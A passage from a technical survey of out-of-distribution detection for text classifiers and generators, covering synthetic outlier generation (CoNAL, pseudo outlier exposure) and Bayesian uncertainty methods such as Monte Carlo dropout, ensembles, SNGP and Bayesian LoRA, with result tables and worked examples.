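with $\lambda = 1$. Each training step compares 40 real texts with 40 generated ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. If two real headlines have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a generated one has 0.8, the penalties are 0 and 0.2, an average of 0.1. The penalty disappears once the generated headline falls to 0.6 or the less certain real one rises to 0.8. (Despite its name, this loss compares confidences. The contrastive losses used on ID data alone compare embeddings.)

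Generated texts that are accidentally ID do little harm under this loss. If a generated sports headline and all the real headlines receive a confidence of 0.99, the penalty is zero, so the classifier does not have to lower its confidence on sports. But the penalty is also zero if a true outlier receives 0.99, and the loss lowers the outlier's confidence only when confidence varies among the real texts. The new loss therefore tolerates errors in the generated data but provides a weaker training signal.

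### What each part of CoNAL contributes

The tests used BERT-base as the classifier and 14 splits of four datasets, with one or more classes held out in each split. The datasets were TREC-10, AG News, a set of tweets labelled by emotion, and TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two people or things in a sentence. The earlier methods included kFolden, which trains several classifiers, each with one known class hidden, and averages their predictions. The table shows AUROC.

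| Training | TREC-10 | AG News | Emotion | TACRED | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis | 79.8 | 76.5 | 89.1 | 45.7 | 72.8 |
| kFolden | 84.7 | 72.5 | 85.3 | 53.1 | 73.9 |
| New loss, Wikipedia text | 81.0 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 45.2 | 73.7 |
| New loss, generated without class names | 88.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 | 49.7 | 77.9 |
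| CoNAL | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure, CoNAL's texts | 74.2 | 85.5 | 91.0 | 53.5 | 76.0 |
| New loss, true class name supplied | 92.0 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 51.2 | 80.6 |
| New loss, real held-out texts | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 | 88.0 |
| Outlier exposure, real held-out texts | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

(The paper prints means of 72.3 for the supervised contrastive row and 74.1 for the Wikipedia row, but the results in those rows average 72.8 and 73.7.)

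CoNAL's mean score was 5.5 points higher than that of kFolden, the best earlier method. The gain varied across datasets, and on TACRED CoNAL was barely better than guessing. Accuracy on the known classes fell by no more than 0.2 points on any dataset.

In the middle rows, training on texts that GPT-J wrote from an instruction and a few ID examples gave results about four points better than training on Wikipedia text with the same loss. This supports using near outliers. Naming new classes added another 1.5 points.

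The method was not very sensitive to the choice of generator. Models with as few as 125 million parameters still helped, and using GPT-J to propose the class names lowered the mean AUROC only to 78.7. A thousand generated texts were enough for some improvement on all four datasets, as measured by a score that combines accuracy with the ability to abstain.

### Describing the outliers to the generator

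*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to classifiers that language-model developers use. Besides toxicity and sentiment classification, it covered detectors of misaligned outputs, as well as reward models, which score a model's answers during training on human preferences. A reward model that gives high scores to unfamiliar kinds of answer could teach the language model to produce them.

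Across nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets, they report a much lower FPR95 than the baseline methods, reaching zero on some pairs, and high accuracy on the ID tasks. But their prompts describe the OOD test datasets. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the prompt even specifies the format of the answers. The generated texts therefore imitate outliers that the developer already knows about.

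This setting is realistic for some systems. The operator of a toxicity filter may know that users will also submit mathematics problems but have no examples of them, and writing a description is easier than building a dataset. But the results are little evidence of how well detection works on outliers that nobody thought to describe. The CoNAL experiments were a harder test of this because the researchers deleted the correct class names.

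The advantage over simple scores also depends on the goal. Abbas and colleagues tested selective classification, in which the system should also decline inputs it would misclassify, and found that MSP did better on two of the pairs.

### Erasing words from familiar texts

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, make outliers without a generator. They start with an ID text and erase the words that seem to matter most to the classifier:

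1. Fine-tune the classifier and fit the Mahalanobis score to its embeddings of the training texts.
2. In each training text, find the token with the highest attention score, a weight that the transformer uses when it builds the text's embedding. Replace the token with a mask.
3. Continue with the next-highest token until the text's Mahalanobis distance exceeds the largest distance found among the ID texts, and keep the result.
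4. Retrain the classifier with these texts as an extra class in the margin-based contrastive loss. During training, put random words in place of the masks.

In their illustration, a film review loses "fantastic", then "impressive", then "very". The remaining text still mentions a cast and a movie but expresses no opinion. Outliers made this way mostly lack the signs of any class, whereas CoNAL's outliers belong to a new class.

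The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with the margin-based loss alone, using RoBERTa-base and the Mahalanobis score throughout.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, margin-based | AUROC, with erased texts | FPR95, margin-based | FPR95, with erased texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| CLINC150, half the training data | Unsupported requests | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 13.9 | 12.1 |
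| SST-2 | Yelp | 64.6 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 60.2 | 36.8 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| News Top-5 | Other news | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| IMDB | Edited IMDB reviews | 60.5 | 60.5 | 61.2 | 93.4 | 93.8 |

On film and business reviews, most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from the contrastive loss. The erased texts changed FPR95 substantially only when SST-2 was the ID data. With BERT they helped little, if at all, but that comparison is uncertain because the paper prints almost identical figures for ordinary fine-tuning and the margin-based loss.

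Using attention to choose which words to erase made little difference on SST-2, where erasing random words instead lowered the AUROC from 92.8 to 92.0. It mattered more for the edited IMDB reviews, where the AUROC fell from 61.2 to 55.7.

Kim and colleagues intended their outliers to lie beyond all the ID texts but no further away than real OOD texts. Nobody can check the second condition without OOD data, and it did not hold for SST-2 in their own measurements. The erased texts had an average distance of about 3,250, compared with 2,220 for Yelp reviews and 1,640 for held-out SST-2 reviews. The erased texts still improved detection, so artificial outliers can help even when they are further away than real ones. But erasing more words than necessary made detection worse, as we would expect from the argument for near outliers.

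### When the real outliers differ from the imagined ones

A classifier that learns to separate ID texts from generated outliers in effect estimates a likelihood ratio, with the generated texts standing in for the unknown OOD distribution. If they represent that distribution badly, the classifier can be worse than useless. One illustration adds imagined training outliers to Li's example of points on a line, where ID points are centred on 0 and real OOD points on 2.

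- If the imagined outliers are centred on 2, the detector flags high values and has an AUROC of 92.1.
- If they are centred on −2, it flags low values, and the AUROC is 7.9.
- If half are centred on each, it flags values far from 0 in either direction, and the AUROC is 85.5.

The last figure equals the AUROC of a perfect model of the ID density alone. In this example, training with varied outliers protects against a wrong guess but is no better than training with none.

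In the CoNAL experiments, guessing the wrong class names was a minor problem. Supplying the true name of the held-out class raised the mean AUROC only from 79.4 to 80.6, while real texts from that class raised it to 88.0 with the same loss. Most of the shortfall relative to real texts therefore came from the texts GPT-J wrote. However, the guessed names were often close to the true ones. When "sadness" was held out, they included "despair" and "disappointment". Xu, Ren and Jia acknowledge that outliers a language model would not expect may still confuse the classifier.

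Research on images gives mixed evidence on less predictable outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used ChatGPT to propose 90 kinds of object without reference to the test sets, which turned out to contain 20 of them. The trained detector also recognised kinds of object not on the list. A quarter of the generated outliers provided most of the benefit.

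*Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports the opposite failure. When a multimodal language model was shown ID images and asked to suggest outliers, its suggestions were too close to those images to help with far-OOD inputs. The remedy was to sketch outliers from text first, generate images of them, and have the model elaborate on those. CoNAL's prompts also contain ID examples, so its outliers could have the same limitation. It was tested only on held-out classes from the same datasets. One precaution is to use several sources of outliers. DROID, an intent detector by Rashwan and colleagues, trains on both artificial and open-domain outliers.

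### When generated texts are in-distribution

Many of the outliers generated for CoNAL were accidentally ID. For TREC-10, 52% of the class names that GPT-3 proposed described known classes, partly because the real classes include very broad ones such as "entity". For AG News, 82% of the names were new, but only 41% of the texts belonged to a new class and about half belonged to a known one. GPT-J copied the style of headlines well but often ignored the requested subject. For example, its headline for "relationships" was about the swimmer Michael Phelps moving house, which a news classifier could reasonably label as sports.

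Training on these texts with outlier exposure cut the TREC-10 classifier's accuracy on known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%. With the contrastive confidence loss, accuracy was 96.4%. To test whether ID questions among the outliers caused the drop, Xu, Ren and Jia mixed real ID questions into a set of real outliers. As the share of ID questions rose, accuracy fell under outlier exposure but remained stable with the contrastive confidence loss.

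The damage is greater when there is less real data to correct the mistakes. TREC-10 had only about 2,800 training questions per split, compared with 100,000 generated texts. When the researchers reduced AG News to 30 training headlines, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by up to 35 points, and the new loss lowered it by less than 10. With 10,000 headlines or more, outlier exposure detected out-of-distribution text better than the new loss despite the contaminated outliers, though it still lowered accuracy slightly. A developer with plenty of labelled data might therefore prefer outlier exposure.

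*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) avoids most of this contamination by matching real requests with wrong intents. Its fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 pairs each request with descriptions of three intents. In half of the examples, the three are a classifier's best guesses, and the target is the correct intent. In the other half, they are random wrong intents, and the target is "out of scope". These requests are out of scope for the intents shown, provided the original labels are right and the intents do not overlap. However, random intents are probably easier to rule out than the plausible candidates a classifier would suggest for a real unsupported request.

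### When the detector learns the generator's style

If every outlier in training is machine-written and every ID text is human-written, the classifier can reduce its loss by recognising machine-written style. It would then accept human-written requests on unfamiliar subjects and might reject familiar requests that users drafted with a chatbot.

The difference between generated and human text is easy to learn. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) tested nine decoder-only models with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, each model's internal activations separated its own output from human text with an AUROC between 93 and 99, even when the texts were matched for length. A simple classifier on fixed embeddings needed only about 25 examples of each kind to detect text from other generators with an AUROC of 89.3.

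The style of machine-generated text cannot explain CoNAL's gains, because its test outliers were real texts from the held-out classes, and a classifier that relied on machine style would have missed them. Relying on style may instead have limited the gains. Replacing the generated texts with real ones raised the mean AUROC by 7.4 points, even when GPT-J was given the correct class name. Style could account for part of that difference, as could generated texts that ignored the requested class.

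Abbas and colleagues run a greater risk of an inflated score because one of their OOD test sets, ToxiGen, is machine-written, so a detector could do well on it by recognising generated text. PnPOOD's gains do not have this problem because people wrote its test posts. The outliers that Kim and colleagues made by erasing words contain no generated prose. Replacing words at random leaves a different sign that the text is artificial, though, because it makes sentences ungrammatical.

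A developer could test for the shortcut by having the same generator write new examples of the known classes and checking how many the detector rejects. Training on these examples, with their correct labels, would also make style a less useful cue. The developer would first have to check that each example fits its class, since GPT-J often failed to write about the class it was given.

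## Bayesian uncertainty compared with distance and likelihood

Unlike outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on examples of what to reject, Bayesian methods need no such examples. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and Bayesian methods measure how much the predictions from those settings differ on a new input. If the predictions agree on ID texts and differ on all others, the amount of disagreement can serve as an OOD score. Researchers dispute whether there is any good reason to expect that pattern.

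### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, $\omega$. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead. The developer chooses a prior $p(\omega)$, which describes how plausible each setting is before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(\omega\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(D)}$$

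The denominator adds up the contributions of every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. In practice, developers draw $M$ settings from an approximate posterior and average their predictions:

$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y\mid x,\omega_m)$$

The entropy of a prediction, $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

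$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + I$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. It measures how much the individual predictions disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a film-review classifier runs four times on each of three inputs, with different weights each time:

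| Four predictions (positive, negative) | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two (0.99, 0.01), two (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first input could be a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot. Every setting of the weights gives the two labels about equal probability, and more training data would not change that. The second could be a question about Mongolia, which each setting labels confidently but arbitrarily. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so mutual information can distinguish the two inputs, but MSP and total entropy cannot. If all four settings happen to label the question positive, as in the third row, neither entropy nor mutual information will detect it.

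### Three approximations and their costs

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest approximation to add to an existing model. Many networks are trained with dropout, and leaving it on afterwards switches off different units in each pass, so the predictions vary. *Wat zei je?* (Xiao, Gomez and Gal, 2020) cites earlier work by Gal showing that these passes approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior if the dropout rate is tuned correctly. The method needs only one trained network, but ten passes take about ten times the computation of one.

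A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. It multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction. When the members are LoRA adapters, they can share the pretrained weights, which saves storage, but the developer must still train each adapter.

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and fits a Gaussian around its weights. With a prior of precision $\lambda$ (the inverse of its variance), the covariance is

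$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $F$ measures how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the weights change. If $J$ records how strongly the logits for a new input respond to each weight, those logits have a covariance of about $J\Sigma J^\top$.

A single weight with $\lambda = 1$ and $F = 99$ has a variance of 1/100, so its standard deviation is 0.1. If an input's logit changes by 2 for each unit change in the weight, the logit has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the training data do not constrain the weight at all, $F = 0$ and the logit's standard deviation rises to 2, because only the prior limits the weight. Predictions for inputs unlike the training data may depend heavily on such weights, so the choice of prior matters a great deal for OOD detection.

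### Disagreement between translations

A translator has no short list of classes over which to compute an entropy. Xiao, Gomez and Gal therefore compared the translations themselves. With dropout on, they generated $N$ translations $y_1,\dots,y_N$ of each sentence and measured how much each pair overlapped, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{BLEUVar}(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\text{BLEU}(y_i,y_j)\big)^2$$

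A pair with a BLEU of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the score, and a pair with a BLEU of 0.1 adds 0.81. The system then shows the user the translation that agrees best with the others.

They trained a Transformer on 4.6 million German–English sentence pairs and gave it Dutch sentences, which share many words with German. For a Dutch sentence about debtor countries, the passes produced different strings of nonsense, including "rivalrivalrival". On a mixture of German and Dutch sentences, BLEUVar with ten passes clearly separated the two languages. When they discarded the translations that each score rated most uncertain, the remaining translations were much better with BLEUVar than with two scores based on output probability.

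Sentence length does not explain the separation. On a scale where 10,000 would mean no overlap between any two translations, the averages for sentences grouped by length ranged from about 1,500 to 2,800 for German and from about 4,800 to 7,000 for Dutch, so every Dutch group scored higher than every German group.

The benefit was smaller on familiar text. For English–German translation with the full training set, the standard beam-search score, based on a translation's probability, ranked ID translations slightly better than the dropout methods did. BLEUVar did better with only 50,000 training pairs, as expected, since epistemic uncertainty should matter most when training data are scarce.

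BLEUVar has two weaknesses as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. First, it counts differences in wording as disagreement. "The meeting was cancelled" and "They called off the meeting" may both be correct, but they share few words. Second, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, approximations of this kind tend to underestimate a model's uncertainty, so the score may miss some OOD inputs.

### When a translator confidently copies its input

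Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared the probabilities that different models give to a translation. This comparison avoids penalising paraphrases. They trained ten large Transformers to translate English into German and tested them on four kinds of OOD input. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| OOD input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
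|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 74.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| English sentences with shuffled words | 82.7 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| French sentences | 21.7 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| German sentences | 34.9 | 76.1 | 89.2 |

The models often copied French and German sentences into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore usually lower for French than for ordinary English, and a detector based on it did far worse than chance. The ten models' probabilities still differed enough that measures of disagreement detected most of these inputs. For the speech transcripts, using disagreement instead of total uncertainty made almost no difference.

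Reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Gales introduced, swaps the two distributions in the divergence that defines mutual information:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\text{KL}}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p), \qquad I_{\text{rev}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m)$$

For the film-review classifier's four conflicting predictions, $I$ is 0.637 and $I_{\text{rev}}$ is 1.61. $I_{\text{rev}}$ grows without limit as one member's probability for a plausible output approaches zero. It is also easier to estimate for whole sentences, because a developer can compute it from translations the ensemble has already generated, whereas an exact estimate of $I$ requires separate samples from every member.

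Mutual information was also sensitive to how the ensemble averaged its members' probabilities. Averaging over the whole sentence instead of at each token reduced the AUROC of mutual information on French from 65.2 to 23.4, while reverse mutual information hardly changed.

Malinin and Gales also tried a score similar to BLEUVar, based on BLEU between the members' translations. It reached only 46.8 on French sentences, despite Xiao's success with Dutch. Copying may explain the difference. If every model copies the French sentence, the outputs match and BLEU shows no disagreement, even though the models gave the copy different probabilities. Xiao's translator produced varied nonsense from the Dutch sentences instead of copying them.

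Reverse mutual information was the best score for detecting OOD text, but total uncertainty was better at predicting translation quality. Malinin and Gales measured how well each score ranked translations by quality, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 100 (perfect). For English–German, total uncertainty scored 45.8 and reverse mutual information 28.9. Ren and colleagues later found a similar division in selective generation, where perplexity predicted quality better on familiar articles and relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) predicted it better on unfamiliar ones.

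Unlike a pure detector, an ensemble can also improve translation quality. Combining the ten models raised it from 28.8 to 30.1 BLEU, which may justify part of the extra computation.

### Dropout against distance on the news summariser

Ren and colleagues included Monte Carlo dropout in their tests of a summariser trained on BBC news. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary perplexity and RMD computed on the output.

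| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, one pass | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Dropout, five passes | 49.6 | 76.8 | 97.0 | 94.4 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 49.7 | 77.4 | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| Output RMD | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Dropout did better than a single pass on every dataset and detected Reddit stories and chats well. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, however, ten dropout passes did no better than guessing, while RMD scored 95.8 with one pass. Going from five passes to ten added at most 1.2 points on these datasets, so using many more would probably not have matched RMD.

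A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that this experiment did not test disagreement. Ren and colleagues generated several summaries with dropout and averaged their perplexities. Suppose ten passes produce ten unrelated summaries, each with a perplexity of 1.5. The average is 1.5, as it would be if all ten passes had produced the same summary with that perplexity, so the score does not reflect how much the passes disagree.

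The reply is somewhat persuasive because a score based on averaged probability had already performed worse than BLEUVar in Xiao's experiments. Ren and colleagues cite both translation studies as the source of their baseline but did not use the disagreement measures those studies recommend. Their result is therefore good evidence against averaged perplexity but only weak evidence against Bayesian uncertainty.

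Disagreement between dropout passes might still have failed on these articles. For some CNN articles, the summariser's entire output was "All images are copyrighted". If it had memorised that sentence, every pass might produce it with similar confidence, as in the third row of the film-review example. Measuring the overlap between the summaries from the ten passes would show whether they disagreed, and would require no further runs of the summariser if the researchers had kept those summaries.

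### Whether uncertainty must grow away from the data

Xiao and colleagues give the usual argument for expecting Bayesian methods to detect OOD inputs. Many settings of the weights may predict the training data equally well but might "widely disagree" on inputs unlike those data.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, reply that hypotheses are not guaranteed to disagree far from the training data either. They imagine a model with only two hypotheses, which are functions whose outputs differ on every input. Once the training data rule out one function, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even far from the data. This follows from exact Bayesian inference, so a better approximation would not change it.

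What matters is the prior over functions, meaning which input–output relationships the model treats as plausible before training. A Gaussian process makes this prior explicit. It is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel $k(x,x')$ that sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the relationship fades with distance:

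$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Suppose the function's value is known exactly at one point. At a distance $d$ from that point, the model's remaining variance is $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, so uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as a detector requires. With $\ell = 1$, the variance is 0 at the point itself, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

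If the prior instead allows only straight lines through the origin, a single exact observation at $x = 1$ fixes the slope, so the remaining variance is 0 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 1{,}000$. Both models apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same observation, but only the first could detect an unfamiliar input.

An ordinary neural network's architecture and the prior over its weights together determine its prior over functions, and few developers choose either with OOD detection in mind. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which a Gaussian process gives the exact posterior. Uncertainty followed the distribution of the data with a cosine activation, as it did with the RBF kernel, but not with the common ReLU activation. Finite networks behaved much like the infinitely wide ones when the researchers sampled their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method.

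They also argue that a good prior for prediction can be a bad one for detection. In one experiment on data with a repeating pattern, the average squared test error was 0.029 with an RBF prior and 0.014 with a prior that favoured periodic functions. But the periodic prior also made the model confident far outside the training data, because it extended the pattern indefinitely.

Text has the same trade-off. A model that treats "beautifully" as praise in any kind of review can label business reviews after training only on film reviews. It should then have little uncertainty about them, so it will not detect the background shift. This suits an operator who wants to accept every input the classifier can handle, but not one who wants to know when the source of the text has changed.

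D'Angelo and Henning's argument refutes the claim that Bayesian inference is inherently good at OOD detection. Their experiments used simple one- and two-dimensional problems and small images rather than pretrained transformers, so they do not show that disagreement fails on text. Malinin and Gales's results show that disagreement can work well, though an operator would need to test it for each system.

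### Making a network sensitive to distance

A third approach builds a suitable prior into the network. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argue that a model's uncertainty should increase with an input's distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on distance from the boundary between classes, so it can be confident about a text that is far from that boundary but also far from all the training texts.

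They derive the requirement by asking which prediction is safest if the true labels of OOD inputs could be anything. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ comes from the ID domain. To minimise the worst-case error, the model should mix its ordinary prediction with a uniform one over $K$ classes:

$$p(y\mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(y\mid x) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

If a film-review classifier assigns a question a 0.97 probability of being "positive", but the question has only a 20% chance of being a film review, the mixed probability is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.594. Estimating $q(x)$ is the OOD detection problem, and the formula does not provide a way to do it.

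Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes the network in two places. The first change limits the size of the weight matrices in the hidden layers, so that the distance between two embeddings stays roughly in proportion to the distance between the inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \le L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, two inputs 10 units apart must have embeddings between 5 and 20 units apart. The lower limit is meant to prevent training from giving an unfamiliar text the same embedding as a familiar one, which can happen when fine-tuning discards the differences between them.

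The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process that uses an RBF kernel. It passes each embedding through fixed random cosine functions to obtain features $\Phi(x)$, then applies a Laplace approximation to the weights on those features. For a given class, the variance of the logit is

$$v(x) = \Phi(x)^\top\Big(I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Phi(x)$$

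where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that class for training text $i$. The network can compute this in a single pass, so SNGP avoids the repeated passes of dropout and the repeated training of an ensemble. However, the developer has to train the network this way from the start of fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues report that SNGP, with BERT as the base model, was competitive with a deep ensemble on CLINC150 and better than other single-network methods. A later paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), averaged results over ten random seeds and found that SNGP detected unsupported requests better than every other method tested, including the ensemble.

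SNGP is consistent with D'Angelo and Henning's premise that the prior matters, and it uses a prior that favours detection. It still needs a good measure of distance between texts. Liu and colleagues assume one that reflects meaning, but background shifts may require one that reflects style. Their formal definition is also flawed, because it uses the average squared distance to all the training data. If half the training inputs lie at 0 and half at 10, that average is 25 at the empty midpoint and 50 at either group, so the midpoint is treated as the most familiar. The RBF output layer works better than the definition, because nearby training texts reduce its variance much more than distant ones do.

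### Is distance a measure of epistemic uncertainty?

Ren and colleagues interpret distance between embeddings as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, although their detector has no posterior over weights. The SNGP variance formula gives this some support. If $p_i(1-p_i)$ had the same value $c$ for every training text, and $N$ were large, the formula would reduce to

$$v(x) \approx \frac{1}{cN}\,\Phi(x)^\top C^{-1}\,\Phi(x), \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$$

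Apart from the factor $1/(cN)$, this is a squared Mahalanobis distance measured from the origin instead of from a class mean. A Bayesian output layer can therefore rank texts much as a distance score does.

However, the Bayesian variance has a factor of $1/N$ that the Mahalanobis distance lacks. Doubling the amount of similar training data halves the variance, because the weights become better known, but leaves the distance of a given text almost unchanged, because the text is just as unusual as before. Distance measures how atypical a text is, whereas epistemic uncertainty measures how much the model still has to learn about it. A rare kind of request that the model has learned well could therefore have a large distance but low epistemic uncertainty.

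### Bayesian fine-tuning of large language models

Estimating a posterior over billions of weights is impractical, so recent work estimates one only for the small matrices that LoRA adds during fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduces Laplace-LoRA, which applies a Laplace approximation to these matrices after ordinary training. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it added 2% to 14% to training time and at most about 5% to memory use, depending on the task. The approximation had to include correlations between weights, because treating each weight separately did not improve calibration consistently.

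Using the result can be more expensive. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared Bayesian LoRA methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During inference, Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than that of the other methods. The alternatives included dropout, ensembles and three newer methods:

- Bayesian LoRA by Backprop (BLoB) learns a mean and a variance for each entry of one LoRA matrix during fine-tuning.
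- ScalaBL learns a distribution over a much smaller set of numbers, one for each dimension of the low-rank update.
- Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds random noise to a finished adapter, choosing the largest amount that keeps its performance on familiar data within a set tolerance.

All of these used about as much memory as an ordinary adapter, because they ran their ten samples one after another, but they were much slower.

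Most tests of these methods under distribution shift measure accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), for example, trained a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other subjects. Accuracy fell from 81.6% on OpenBookQA to 37.9% on law and 37.5% on engineering, while average calibration error rose from 5.7% to 16.5% and 20.4%, respectively. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning was more accurate on engineering, at 41.2%.

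A well-calibrated model can still be poor at detecting OOD text. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one constant. Suppose a two-class model gives an ID text a logit gap of 5 and an OOD text a gap of 3. Their top probabilities are 0.993 and 0.953, and dividing the logits by 2 changes them to 0.924 and 0.818. These probabilities may be more realistic, but the order of the texts is the same, so the AUROC of MSP does not change.

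Temperature scaling was also competitive with BLoB and TFB on calibration itself, at every model size Samplawski and colleagues tested on OpenBookQA. The Bayesian methods helped most when the training set was small, and their advantage disappeared as it grew. Fine-tuning also teaches the model little on many of the usual datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was little new knowledge for the adapter to be uncertain about.

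Their clearest evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from radiology scans with heavy noise added. After ordinary fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model was confident in its wrong answers to questions about these scans. With the Bayesian methods, it was much less confident in them. Temperature scaling again did about as well. The experiment did not measure whether uncertainty could separate noisy scans from clean ones, so it is only indirect evidence about detection.

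Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, tested OOD detection with RoBERTa-large. They studied how to choose the scale of the prior, which can substantially affect the posterior.

Their method chooses the prior before fine-tuning. It compares the pretrained model's errors on pairs of training examples. If examples that depend on the weights in similar ways also have similar errors, one change to the weights could correct them together, so the prior should allow large changes. Let $r_n$ be the error on example $n$ and $g_n$ the gradient of the model's output with respect to the adapted weights. The estimated variance of the weight changes is

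$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} r_n r_m\,(g_n\cdot g_m)}{\sum_{n\neq m}(g_n\cdot g_m)^2}$$

For a LoRA update of rank $r$ and scaling constant $\alpha$, this gives a prior precision of $\lambda = \alpha/\sqrt{\hat\theta r}$. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 halves the precision. The developer does not need to repeat the search for each rank.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that this prior gave better calibration than the two alternatives they tested, ordinary fine-tuning and a standard Bayesian selection method, but they describe its OOD detection only as competitive. That is unsurprising, because the estimate of how far the weights should move uses only the fine-tuning data, so it contains no information about how predictions should vary on unfamiliar texts.

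### What each family needs and detects

In the comparison below, the entries for Bayesian methods are less certain than the others because few studies have tested these methods on the same texts as distance and likelihood scores.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Detects best | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence (MSP, energy) | Labelled ID texts | Almost none beyond the classifier | New classes | Background shifts |
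| Perplexity | A language model fitted to ID texts | One pass through that model | Changes in style or source | Repetitive or predictable text |
| Likelihood ratio | A fine-tuned model and a background model | A pass through each model | Text from other domains | Some requests close to the ID data |
| Distance, frozen model | A sample of ID texts | One pass and a stored covariance matrix or set of vectors | Text from other domains | New classes in a familiar domain |
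| Distance, fine-tuned classifier | Labelled ID texts | A stored covariance matrix or set of vectors | New classes | Background shifts |
| Relative distance (RMD) | ID texts and varied background text | Two stored covariance matrices | Unfamiliar inputs to summarisers and translators | Text that resembles the training data in wording |
| Monte Carlo dropout, measuring disagreement | A network trained with dropout | Several passes per input | Inputs that produce inconsistent outputs | Errors that every pass repeats |
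| Deep ensemble, measuring disagreement | Several trained networks or adapters | Repeated training and several passes | Inputs on which the members differ, even if each is confident | Errors that every member shares |
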